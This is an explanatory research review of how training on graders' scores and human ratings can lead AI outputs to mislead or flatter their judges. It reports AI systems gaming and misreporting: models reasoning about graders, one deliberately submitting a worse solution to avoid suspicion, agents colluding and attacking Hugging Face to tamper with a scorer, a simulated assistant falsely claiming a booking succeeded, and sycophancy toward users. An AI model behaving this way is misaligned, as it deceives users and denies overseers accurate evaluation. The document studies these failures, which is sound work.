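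Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. An objective based on the person's initial standards can lock those standards in. If Bob already believes the theories when training starts, the system will keep him convinced. An objective based on his final standards ignores what he wanted before the system influenced him. They liken ordinary training on human ratings to this second objective, because raters judge an output after reading it. They warn that such training may reward flattery, an authoritative manner or hiding information. They also try requiring that every version of the person prefer the result to having no system. This is safe, but for both Bob and Diana it allows the system only to do nothing.

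For a bridge report, we can avoid most of this problem by applying the standards the reviewer had before she read any of the system's reports, together with the facts she would have afterwards. Carroll and colleagues mention the similar idea of evaluating the AI's actions by correct beliefs instead of the user's own, so that the AI doesn't benefit from deceiving the user. Under this convention, a report gets no credit for teaching the reviewer what makes a report good. That matters little for bridge reports, but a lot for a philosophical essay that succeeds by changing what its readers count as a good argument.

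A perfect judge would also be hard to find. Philosophers have described an ideal observer who is fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm, and Carroll and colleagues note that one of them, Roderick Firth, even made the observer omniscient. Carroll and colleagues expect that no real person will reach such a state, and they doubt that a person has a single true reward function. The test therefore gives a clear answer only when the reviewer's earlier and later standards agree.

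### Lessons, briefs and advertisements

Some work is meant to change its readers. A lesson should teach pupils to do something new, a legal brief should persuade a court to favor one side, and an advertisement should sell a product.

The judge of a text may be a different person from the reader it is meant to persuade. An advertising agency, for example, might ask a reviewer to score drafts by how well they will sell. She is then assessing persuasiveness, and a draft that leads her to predict its sales correctly has informed her, even if it later sways the buyers. Her score can be accurate even if the product isn't good for anybody.

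There is a good case that someone can specify such a deliverable without mentioning its effect, because people already write specifications of this kind. A school can ask for an error-free lesson on long division that uses only terms the class has met and includes ten exercises with answers. A law firm can require that every case cited in a brief exists and supports the point it is cited for, and that the brief deals with the main precedents against it. A client can demand an advertisement with the true price and no false claims. One can check all of this without watching anyone react. The specification can even mention a reader, as long as it describes that reader fully. For example, it can require a lesson to give every fact needed by a pupil who knows subtraction and the multiplication tables. Whether the lesson meets that requirement doesn't depend on how any actual pupil responds.

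But these specifications don't quite describe what the client wanted. A lesson can meet every requirement and still bore the class. Carroll and colleagues say that for educational assistants and therapy chatbots, beneficial influence may be the main reason to have the system. A school that cares whether pupils can divide will eventually look at their test results, and if it chooses lessons by those results, the objective becomes world-directed.

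This needn't be alarming for lessons, because the test still separates good influence from bad. A pupil who knew everything relevant would be glad to have learned division, but would think less of a lesson that raised her result by drilling the questions that usually come up. The test works less well for advertisements. Two advertisements can make the same true claims and sell very differently because one has a better tune, and a client who wants sales will choose the one that sells more. So both lessons and advertisements have an output-directed specification, but the one for lessons comes closer to what the client wants.

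A developer could try to close the gap by scoring advertisements with a frozen model of the buyers. Real buyers' reactions would then not affect the score, so the objective would be output-directed in form. But the system would still search for advertisements that sway the model, and the more accurate the model, the better those advertisements would work on people.

### One act of reading

If swaying is the problem, it seems natural to remove the reward for swaying and keep the reward for informing. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues, which ignored gains from changing users' preferences in the recommender simulation, can also ignore gains from changing any other part of the world the designer marks as *delicate*. In one of their examples, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent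 pushes the person into the water. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round.

The agent can do this because it has another route to the ice cream. In the causal diagram for a scored report, the only route to the score is through the reviewer's impression. Suppose the developer treats that impression as delicate and calculates each score as if the reviewer had the impression left by the careful report. The careful, smooth and soothing reports then all score 6. The average is also 6, so training reinforces none of them. This removes the reward for writing a good report along with the reward for swaying the reviewer.

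A finer division might help, in which the developer separates the reviewer's beliefs about the bridge from her mood and disregards only gains made through her mood. That would exclude gains from compliments, if the developer could measure her mood. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a designer has to decide how to divide the world into variables, that beliefs and other psychological states can be hard to observe, and that choosing which of them are delicate is an ethical decision. Carroll and colleagues add in their 2023 paper that there may be no clean boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences.

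Even complete knowledge of the reviewer's mind would not be enough to tell whether a report informed or swayed her. In the earlier example of one report on two bridges, she concludes both times that the corrosion readings are complete. This is true of the first bridge, so the report has informed her, but false of the second, where it has swayed her. Since everything in her head is the same in both cases, no division of her impression into parts could keep the first effect and remove the second. Somebody has to check the inspection records, where the difference lies, and a reviewer who could do that for every report would not have had to rely on the two pages.

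## Being selected by a score and aiming at it

Training on the reviewer's marks makes the smooth bridge report more common, and anyone who reads the inspection file can see that this report sways her. But we can't tell from this whether the system is trying to sway her. The roads department gets the same misleading report whether the system is working out what she will like or has picked up a way of writing that she happens to reward.

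### Swaying with no judge in mind

Imagine a report writer so simple that training can change only one thing about it: the probability $p$ that it mentions the missing readings. The reviewer gives a 6 to reports with that sentence and an 8 to reports without it. Let $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of including the sentence. A round of training that reinforces above-average reports changes $\theta$, on average, by

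$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, p(1-p)(6-8)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. This is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so the sentence keeps getting rarer. If it starts out in 90% of reports and $\eta$ is 0.1, it appears in only 10% of them after about 130 rounds. Most reports now sway the reviewer by omission, but training has changed only one number. The writer has nowhere to keep a fact about the reviewer, not even the fact that she exists.

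Selecting among drafts can have the same result without changing the writer. Suppose the writer still mentions the missing readings in 90% of its drafts, and the operator asks for 16 drafts and delivers the one with the highest score. Drafts that don't mention the missing readings score higher, so the delivered report won't mention them if at least one of the 16 drafts doesn't. The chance of that is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%.

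Halberstadt (2021), in *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim*, compares training with evolution. Evolution favours animals that leave more descendants, but it hasn't made people want descendants above all else, and they use birth control. He asks whether a superhuman version of GPT-3, a model that learned by predicting how texts continue, might hack the internet to make every article identical and easy to predict. He thinks this is unlikely because a hack improves predictions only once it works very well, so training has no small steps towards it to reward.

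That reasoning is less reassuring about judged outputs. One warm phrase in a report might raise its score by a tenth of a point and a second phrase by another tenth, so training can build up flattery in small steps even if it can't build up a plan to hack the internet.

A score can also shape outputs while a system is in use. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, had GPT-4 write Twitter posts and refine them over several rounds to increase engagement. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. This happened without any training signal, and even when the instructions told the model to avoid toxicity. The model did have a goal concerning its readers, because its instructions gave it one. The toxicity was a side effect of pursuing that goal, so it is no evidence that the model wanted to upset anyone.

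### What an aim would add

A misleading report is a fault in the output whether or not the system aims at the reviewer's approval. Knowing whether it does helps mainly in predicting how it will behave when circumstances change. Suppose the department announces that a new reviewer will have the inspection file. A system that only has a habit of not mentioning missing readings will keep leaving them out, and its marks will drop until further training changes the habit. A system that aims at the reviewer's approval will start mentioning them at once. It may stop again when the old reviewer returns, and it may look for other ways to get high marks, such as finding out how the reviewer scores reports.

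The habit is therefore easier to catch, since it shows up even when somebody is checking. A system that aims at approval can give good reports for as long as the checks are good, so evidence of the aim has to come from behaviour that changes with the system's beliefs about its judge. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because a system could acquire a general habit of working out what the judge wants and supplying it, and that habit would have most of the same effects as an aim.

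### Turner on reward

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a general case against confusing the two in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward is the number a training program gives an output, like the reviewer's mark. In Turner's account, reward changes the system by strengthening whatever computations led to the output, and whether the system ends up wanting reward depends on which computations training has strengthened. Turner thought many people took it for granted that a very capable trained system would want reward, a claim that needs an argument because it doesn't follow from the definition of training.

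He calls a system a reward optimizer if, when it can either get the reward without doing the task or do the task without getting the reward, it reliably chooses the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would take the reward and skip the pizza. By this standard, the one-number report writer isn't a reward optimizer, even if it collects many undeserved points.

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. These adjust the probabilities of outputs directly from their scores, as in the example above, without teaching the system to predict rewards and plan with those predictions. This restriction is significant, since a system that plans this way can choose an output because it expects a high score. Language models don't fit neatly into either category, because companies often train them with policy gradients, but a model that writes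 out a plan before answering can include the score in the plan.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, that wanting reward could become a system's main goal only if it started early in training, when the system wouldn't yet know what reward was. Language models have read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before anyone scores them, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that training won't produce it spontaneously.

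He also thinks that most so-called reward hacking, such as cheating on coding tests, shows only that models find unintended ways to score well. When Anthropic tried to nudge its Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

### Building a system to satisfy an evaluator

Turner separately argues against designing a system to want good evaluations. Suppose a developer who wants diamonds builds an evaluator that rates plans by how many diamonds they seem likely to produce, and an actor that wants only high ratings. The actor has a reason to search for plans that the evaluator overrates, and it will find more of them as it becomes more capable.

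Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to take school seriously. One wants her to judge that he is working hard, so he gains by learning what fools her. The other wants to work hard, so he has no use for fooling her, and he might walk away from friends who are talking about video games because he expects to be distracted in class. Turner objects to making the score an agent's goal because he is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an intelligence at the level of the actor it scores, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the actor. He doesn't object to scoring outputs during training, which might produce either kind of agent.

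In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked what the alternative was and why it would be less risky. He argued that somebody still has to teach the system to value hard work or diamonds, and that the lesson can go slightly wrong. He imagined a child who values challenging things that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the plan that produced them, and end up with a system that values pictures. Shah added that an evaluator can have errors as long as it is robust enough that the system can't exploit them.

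Turner replied that the two kinds of imperfection are not equally bad. A system that values diamonds tries not to fool itself about them, since mistakes would leave it with fewer diamonds, whereas a system that values ratings looks for the evaluator's mistakes. Shah accepted that the designs differ but thought it unclear which was better. A system with a slightly wrong goal also keeps producing things that are excellent by its own standard but poor by the standard of the people in charge.

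For judged outputs, each of them has a point. If the bridge system aims at marks, any gain in its ability can go into better guesses about the reviewer. If it aims at writing a good report but has a slightly wrong idea of one, it has no reason to make that idea worse. This favours Turner. But the system would learn its idea of a good report from the reviewer's marks, which rank the smooth report above the careful one. A direct goal learned from those marks could be to write smooth reports, and the system would then not mention the missing readings, even without considering the reviewer.

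### Models that write about their graders

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can search that reasoning for mentions of a grader, the usual term in this work for an automated judge. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) did so in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story a task presents. They tracked o3 through a stage of capabilities training that came before any safety training.

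The share of alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tests. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on hard engineering tasks. In one test, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

In another test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and it wrote increasingly about being evaluated as training went on. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would block deployment, they saw no such increase. A mere verbal habit should have appeared under both rules, so the model's reasoning depended on the consequences of its score.

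A model can write about a grader without trying to satisfy it, though. In one test, the model gives private answers to a survey and is then asked for a copy to give to a safety board, which will refuse upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. Over training, the model considered more and more ideas about what the test rewarded, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't tell directly from what the model wrote why it misbehaved. Turner similarly says that phrases like "to get higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "to do well" or an echo of texts about AI.

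Later training makes this evidence harder to use. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% by release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers were still working on a way to tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

Some evidence therefore comes from models' internal activity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reviews three system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes about its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers pushed Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader,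 the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests the representation had been helping it score well. This is better evidence than any remark in the reasoning, although interfering with a model's internals can also make it worse at its task for other reasons.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a run in which the model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A system that only maximised its score would have submitted the perfect solution, so in this run the model was also taking a possible checker into account.

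### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested the link between belief and behaviour more directly. They reasoned that if a model tries to satisfy its grader, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Stating the grader's preference in the instructions is a simple way to change those beliefs, but a capable model may take that for a test. In one of their examples, a model said it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

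They therefore gave models new beliefs through further training on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents described what different parties prefer and never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. One copy of a model might learn that OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. The researchers then measured the gap

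$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, $G_f$ means that the copy believes the grader wants $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that it believes the developer wants the alternative. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, since a rate that is already near 0 or 100% has little room to move.

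The method had to set two parties' preferences against each other, because in early trials with only one party's preference, models assumed that the other parties shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. With opposed preferences, the method mostly identified whom a model had been trained to please. However, a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader's preference in three of four sets of tasks.

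The gap in favour of the grader grew across four stages of o3's capabilities training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can complete the task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it believed the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

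The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, and it largely stopped once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have produced similar rates under both beliefs about the grader, so much of the model's behaviour in this test depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. That dependence could make the model look honest to any developer whose grader checks for honesty, without making it honest anywhere else.

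The evidence comes from one training run, studied before safety training and mostly on short programming tasks, and the extra training may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method also can't distinguish between seeking approval for its own sake and seeking it as a means to something else. The results don't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because the grader in the promise test rewards doing the task.

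### When training rewards cheating

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) is about what a model learns when its training rewards cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite it as showing that rewarding unintended behaviour can lead to misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

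Wider misbehaviour shows that the model learned more than a particular trick, but it isn't clear that it learned to pursue scores, because misbehaviour outside training may earn no score. The model may instead have learned something about what sort of system it is, for instance that it breaks rules when doing so is rewarded. Inoculation prompting offers some support for this reading. Developers tell the model during training that the behaviour they are about to reward is acceptable, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the wider misbehaviour. If rewarding the same behaviour has different effects depending on what the model was told about it, scores alone don't determine which goals the model learns.

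Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave the late version of o3 some of the tests from Anthropic's work and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's results, because successful reward hacking stayed very rare in that part of o3's training.

Two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provide more direct evidence about graders. Both learned to obtain rewards during training by cheating on coding tests. On a choice between two coding styles, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points to 86 after this training for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so at least gpt-oss-120b had become more responsive to graders in a broader sense. Kimi's smaller rise suggests that training on cheating doesn't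 always have such a strong effect.

### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

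METR judged that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to produce the required data for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, so they spent days looking for ways to mislead or alter the scoring. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the data the agents already had would have passed.

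These agents held back the data and worked around a check that didn't exist, so their behaviour followed their beliefs about the scorer even where those beliefs were wrong. A habit of cheating doesn't explain this well, because agents with only that habit would have submitted the data.

The agents' exact goals are less clear. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs on purpose, to gather information about the scorer for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't normally do that, although some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway and so had little to lose.

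Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary under the same title that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. So in most cases the judge they hoped to get past was a program, and their plans were closer to tampering than to persuasion.

The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators analysed only those that had joined the exchange of messages, and most of the activity came from a single unreleased model. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, so they couldn't make the choice between honest success and a high score on which Turner's definition depends. The investigation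 did not cover earlier incidents during training, and it did not establish how the agents came to care about the scorer.

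## How far outputs trained on human ratings mislead or flatter people

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get past a program. Many AI systems also learn from the ratings of people, who may accept a wrong answer because it is argued persuasively or prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers have looked for both effects in experiments with human evaluators, in reward models and in records of real conversations.

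### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong. The researchers did not tell the models to deceive anyone, and they used two tasks with known answers.

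The first task comes from a reading test called QuALITY. The model gets a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and two possible answers. It picks one and argues for it. The second task comes from APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model writes a program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

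For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model fitted to people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and another fitted to choices on Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two replies to their request. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model for the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

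People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers could read the full story and had 3 minutes per judgment. For the programming task, 10 students had 10 minutes per judgment and could run each program on their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | Mistaken judgments overall, before → after |
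| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, although the outputs were correct barely more often. With the first reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. Laziness doesn't explain this, because readers used the full 3 minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

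The evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. The reading model's arguments contained invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and sometimes included invented statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

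Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models got better at the tasks, and people's acceptance of their wrong outputs rose much less. So the evaluators' mistakes seem to come from what the reward favoured rather than from reinforcement training itself.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that they had planned to build on this experiment but found problems in its code. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strongly ordinary training does so.

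During training on the reading task, the code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the questions, and it rated about 86 to 88% of them insufficient. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, without any of the story. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model, unable to recognise it, had little to reward except a convincing argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

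They complain that the original paper never mentions these choices. An appendix table does leave the story out of its list of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the story out for the model that answered the questions, which did see the story's opening, so readers couldn't have learned much from the table.

Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena type of reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training as the reward rose, whereas with the original code it had slipped while the reward rose.

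To find out which change mattered, the researchers kept the new model and the new prompts but removed most of the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the run didn't meet their definition of reward hacking. They write elsewhere that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking in the original experiment. This run counts against that claim, because the information was missing again and the hacking didn't return. The newer model or the prompts must have made some difference, but the researchers didn't have the computing budget to find out which. Their definition is also strict, since it excludes a model whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays at chance.

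Also, no people judged the rerun's outputs, so it can't show whether evaluators would accept fewer wrong answers from the repaired model. It left out the other reward model, which had the same fault, and the programming task. For that task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

The December 2025 forum version of the critique includes a reply from Wen's team. They say the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because a person with a few minutes can't check a long article either. They still consider the deception of human evaluators unintended, because they did not prompt the models to deceive, train them on examples of deception or explicitly reward it. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading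 laboratories may face the same problem. They concede that intention is a matter of degree and that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

Much of the disagreement is thus about whether to call this training ordinary. The results on the mechanism are consistent. Training made answers more accurate when the reward depended on correctness, as in Wen and colleagues' extra experiment, and when the reward model could read the story, as in the rerun. It made them more convincing when the reward model had only the argument. The bridge reviewer is in the same position as that reward model, because she has only the two pages. But the system that writes for her has the inspection records and could write the careful report, whereas the reading model could rarely have given a well-founded answer.

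For this reason, the reading figures are weak evidence about a model that has the facts and a reward model that can check them. The programming figures are more reliable. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, the students could run the code, and the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. Still, the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% comes from one small model, ten students and a reward that only imitated human ratings, and nobody in this dispute has rerun the experiment.

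*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri also co-authored, argues that many studies in this area need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes or implies even when it is false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants. They also found that people choosing between two answers were more likely to pick the one that matched the user's beliefs, with truthfulness and other qualities held constant. But Wen and colleagues point out that, to test whether such answers fool people, they used a model they had instructed to mislead.

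A preference for agreement among raters doesn't have to make a trained model more sycophantic, because raters also like correct answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training a fraction $p$ of the model's answers agree with it. Let $r$ be the reward an answer gets and $\beta$ the optimisation pressure. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The fraction that agrees then changes by

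$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ is its average over the correcting ones, and $Z$ is its average over all answers. Sycophancy increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

In the simplest case, every agreeing answer gets one point more than every correcting one. If the model agrees 20% of the time before training, training raises that to about 40% with $\beta = 1$ and about 65% with $\beta = 2$. If the model is confident of the facts and agrees only 1% of the time, training with $\beta = 1$ raises that to less than 3%. The same difference in reward therefore increases agreement most when the model is unsure.

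The averages of $e^{\beta r}$ give extra weight to answers with very high rewards, so strong optimisation can reverse the effect of weak optimisation. Suppose a reward model usually scores corrections above agreement, but one draft in 40 agrees so charmingly that it outscores all the others. An operator who requests two drafts and delivers the higher-scoring one will deliver such a draft about 5% of the time. If the operator requests 100 drafts and delivers the best, this rises to about 92%. A reward model that gives honest answers higher scores on average can therefore still promote flattery when optimisation is strong enough.

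Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement with the user above correction. Their prompts either added a user's false belief to a factual question, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged a first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

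This gap predicted the effect of choosing the best of more drafts. The delivered answer became sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others. A version of the model trained further on the reward was also more sycophantic than one without that training.

The 30 to 40% is a share of prompts that the researchers designed to tempt a model into agreeing, so it doesn't measure how often assistants flatter people in practice. These reward models scored the correction higher on most of the prompts, even though the user was pressing for the wrong answer.

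### When users supply the ratings

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

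OpenAI's usual tests had not caught the problem. The update scored well on automated evaluations, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. Like the new reward, the trial largely measured whether users liked the answers, so it was unlikely to expose sycophantic answers that they liked. OpenAI had made several changes at once and gave no figures for the effect of each, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs data contributed.

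In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the trained assistant told users it had made a booking when the booking had failed. In another, it encouraged a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week.

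They also varied how many users were susceptible. When only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and gave it to them, while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of its conversations would have found little wrong. Adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad examples both helped in some settings, but led to subtler manipulation in others.

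The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users are like them. It does show that susceptible users can shape a model's behaviour even when they are rare. Training can produce a model that responds differently to different people whenever the conversation contains clues about them.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution in some of these conversations and wrote a user's romantic messages word for word in others. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000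 conversations.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs up more often than average. Where the harm was visible in the conversation, users still approved more often than average if they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They approved much less often if they had acted on the assistant's advice or accepted its judgments in ways that went against their own values, and they expressed regret in many of these conversations.

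This pattern is close to the test for swaying, which is whether a judge would keep her mark after learning everything relevant. Users who regretted a message had learned something relevant and gave low ratings, while users who had come to believe something false hadn't found out and gave high ones. The comparison is rough, because a rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. But if a risk of distorted beliefs put users off, one would expect lower ratings, and the researchers found higher ones.

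### Users and paid raters

Users and paid raters judge AI outputs in different circumstances, though companies often speak of human feedback as if it were one thing. An answer that praises the question or takes the user's side in a quarrel is about the user herself, whereas a paid rater usually reads praise meant for someone else. A user can also press a feedback button for any reason or none, while a rater works from guidelines and the company can compare her verdicts with those of other raters.

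A model also has more opportunity to adapt to a user than to a paid rater. A user may reveal what she hopes to hear during an hour's conversation, and the model can adjust its answers to suit her. A paid rater usually sees only finished answers, often to a request she didn't write. Training on many raters' choices rewards whatever pleases raters in general, and rewards a model less for identifying individuals who respond to encouragement that most people would reject.

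Users have one advantage over paid raters, since they often see the consequences of an output. Someone who asked for a program knows whether it ran, while a paid rater may have to guess. When an output's faults show up quickly, users' ratings could be the better guide to quality, provided that the company collects them after the faults have appeared.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that raters who wrote the prompt reward agreement more than independent raters do. A rater who shares a prompt's mistaken belief will tend to mark a correction down, and the person who wrote the prompt is the most likely to share it. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment used one reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, from people who had written their own requests, and another trained on ratings from people who were given the question. Training with either one led evaluators to accept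 wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often. But neither reward model had access to the story the questions were about, so the comparison can't settle whether prompt writers reward agreement more.

Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts chosen to elicit risky answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and let the reward model pick the best. Letting it pick from more answers didn't change the share of risky ones much. The reward model therefore didn't show the strong preference for risky answers that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it did little to screen them out. The prompts were unrealistic, and the model that classified the answers sometimes gave similar ones different labels.

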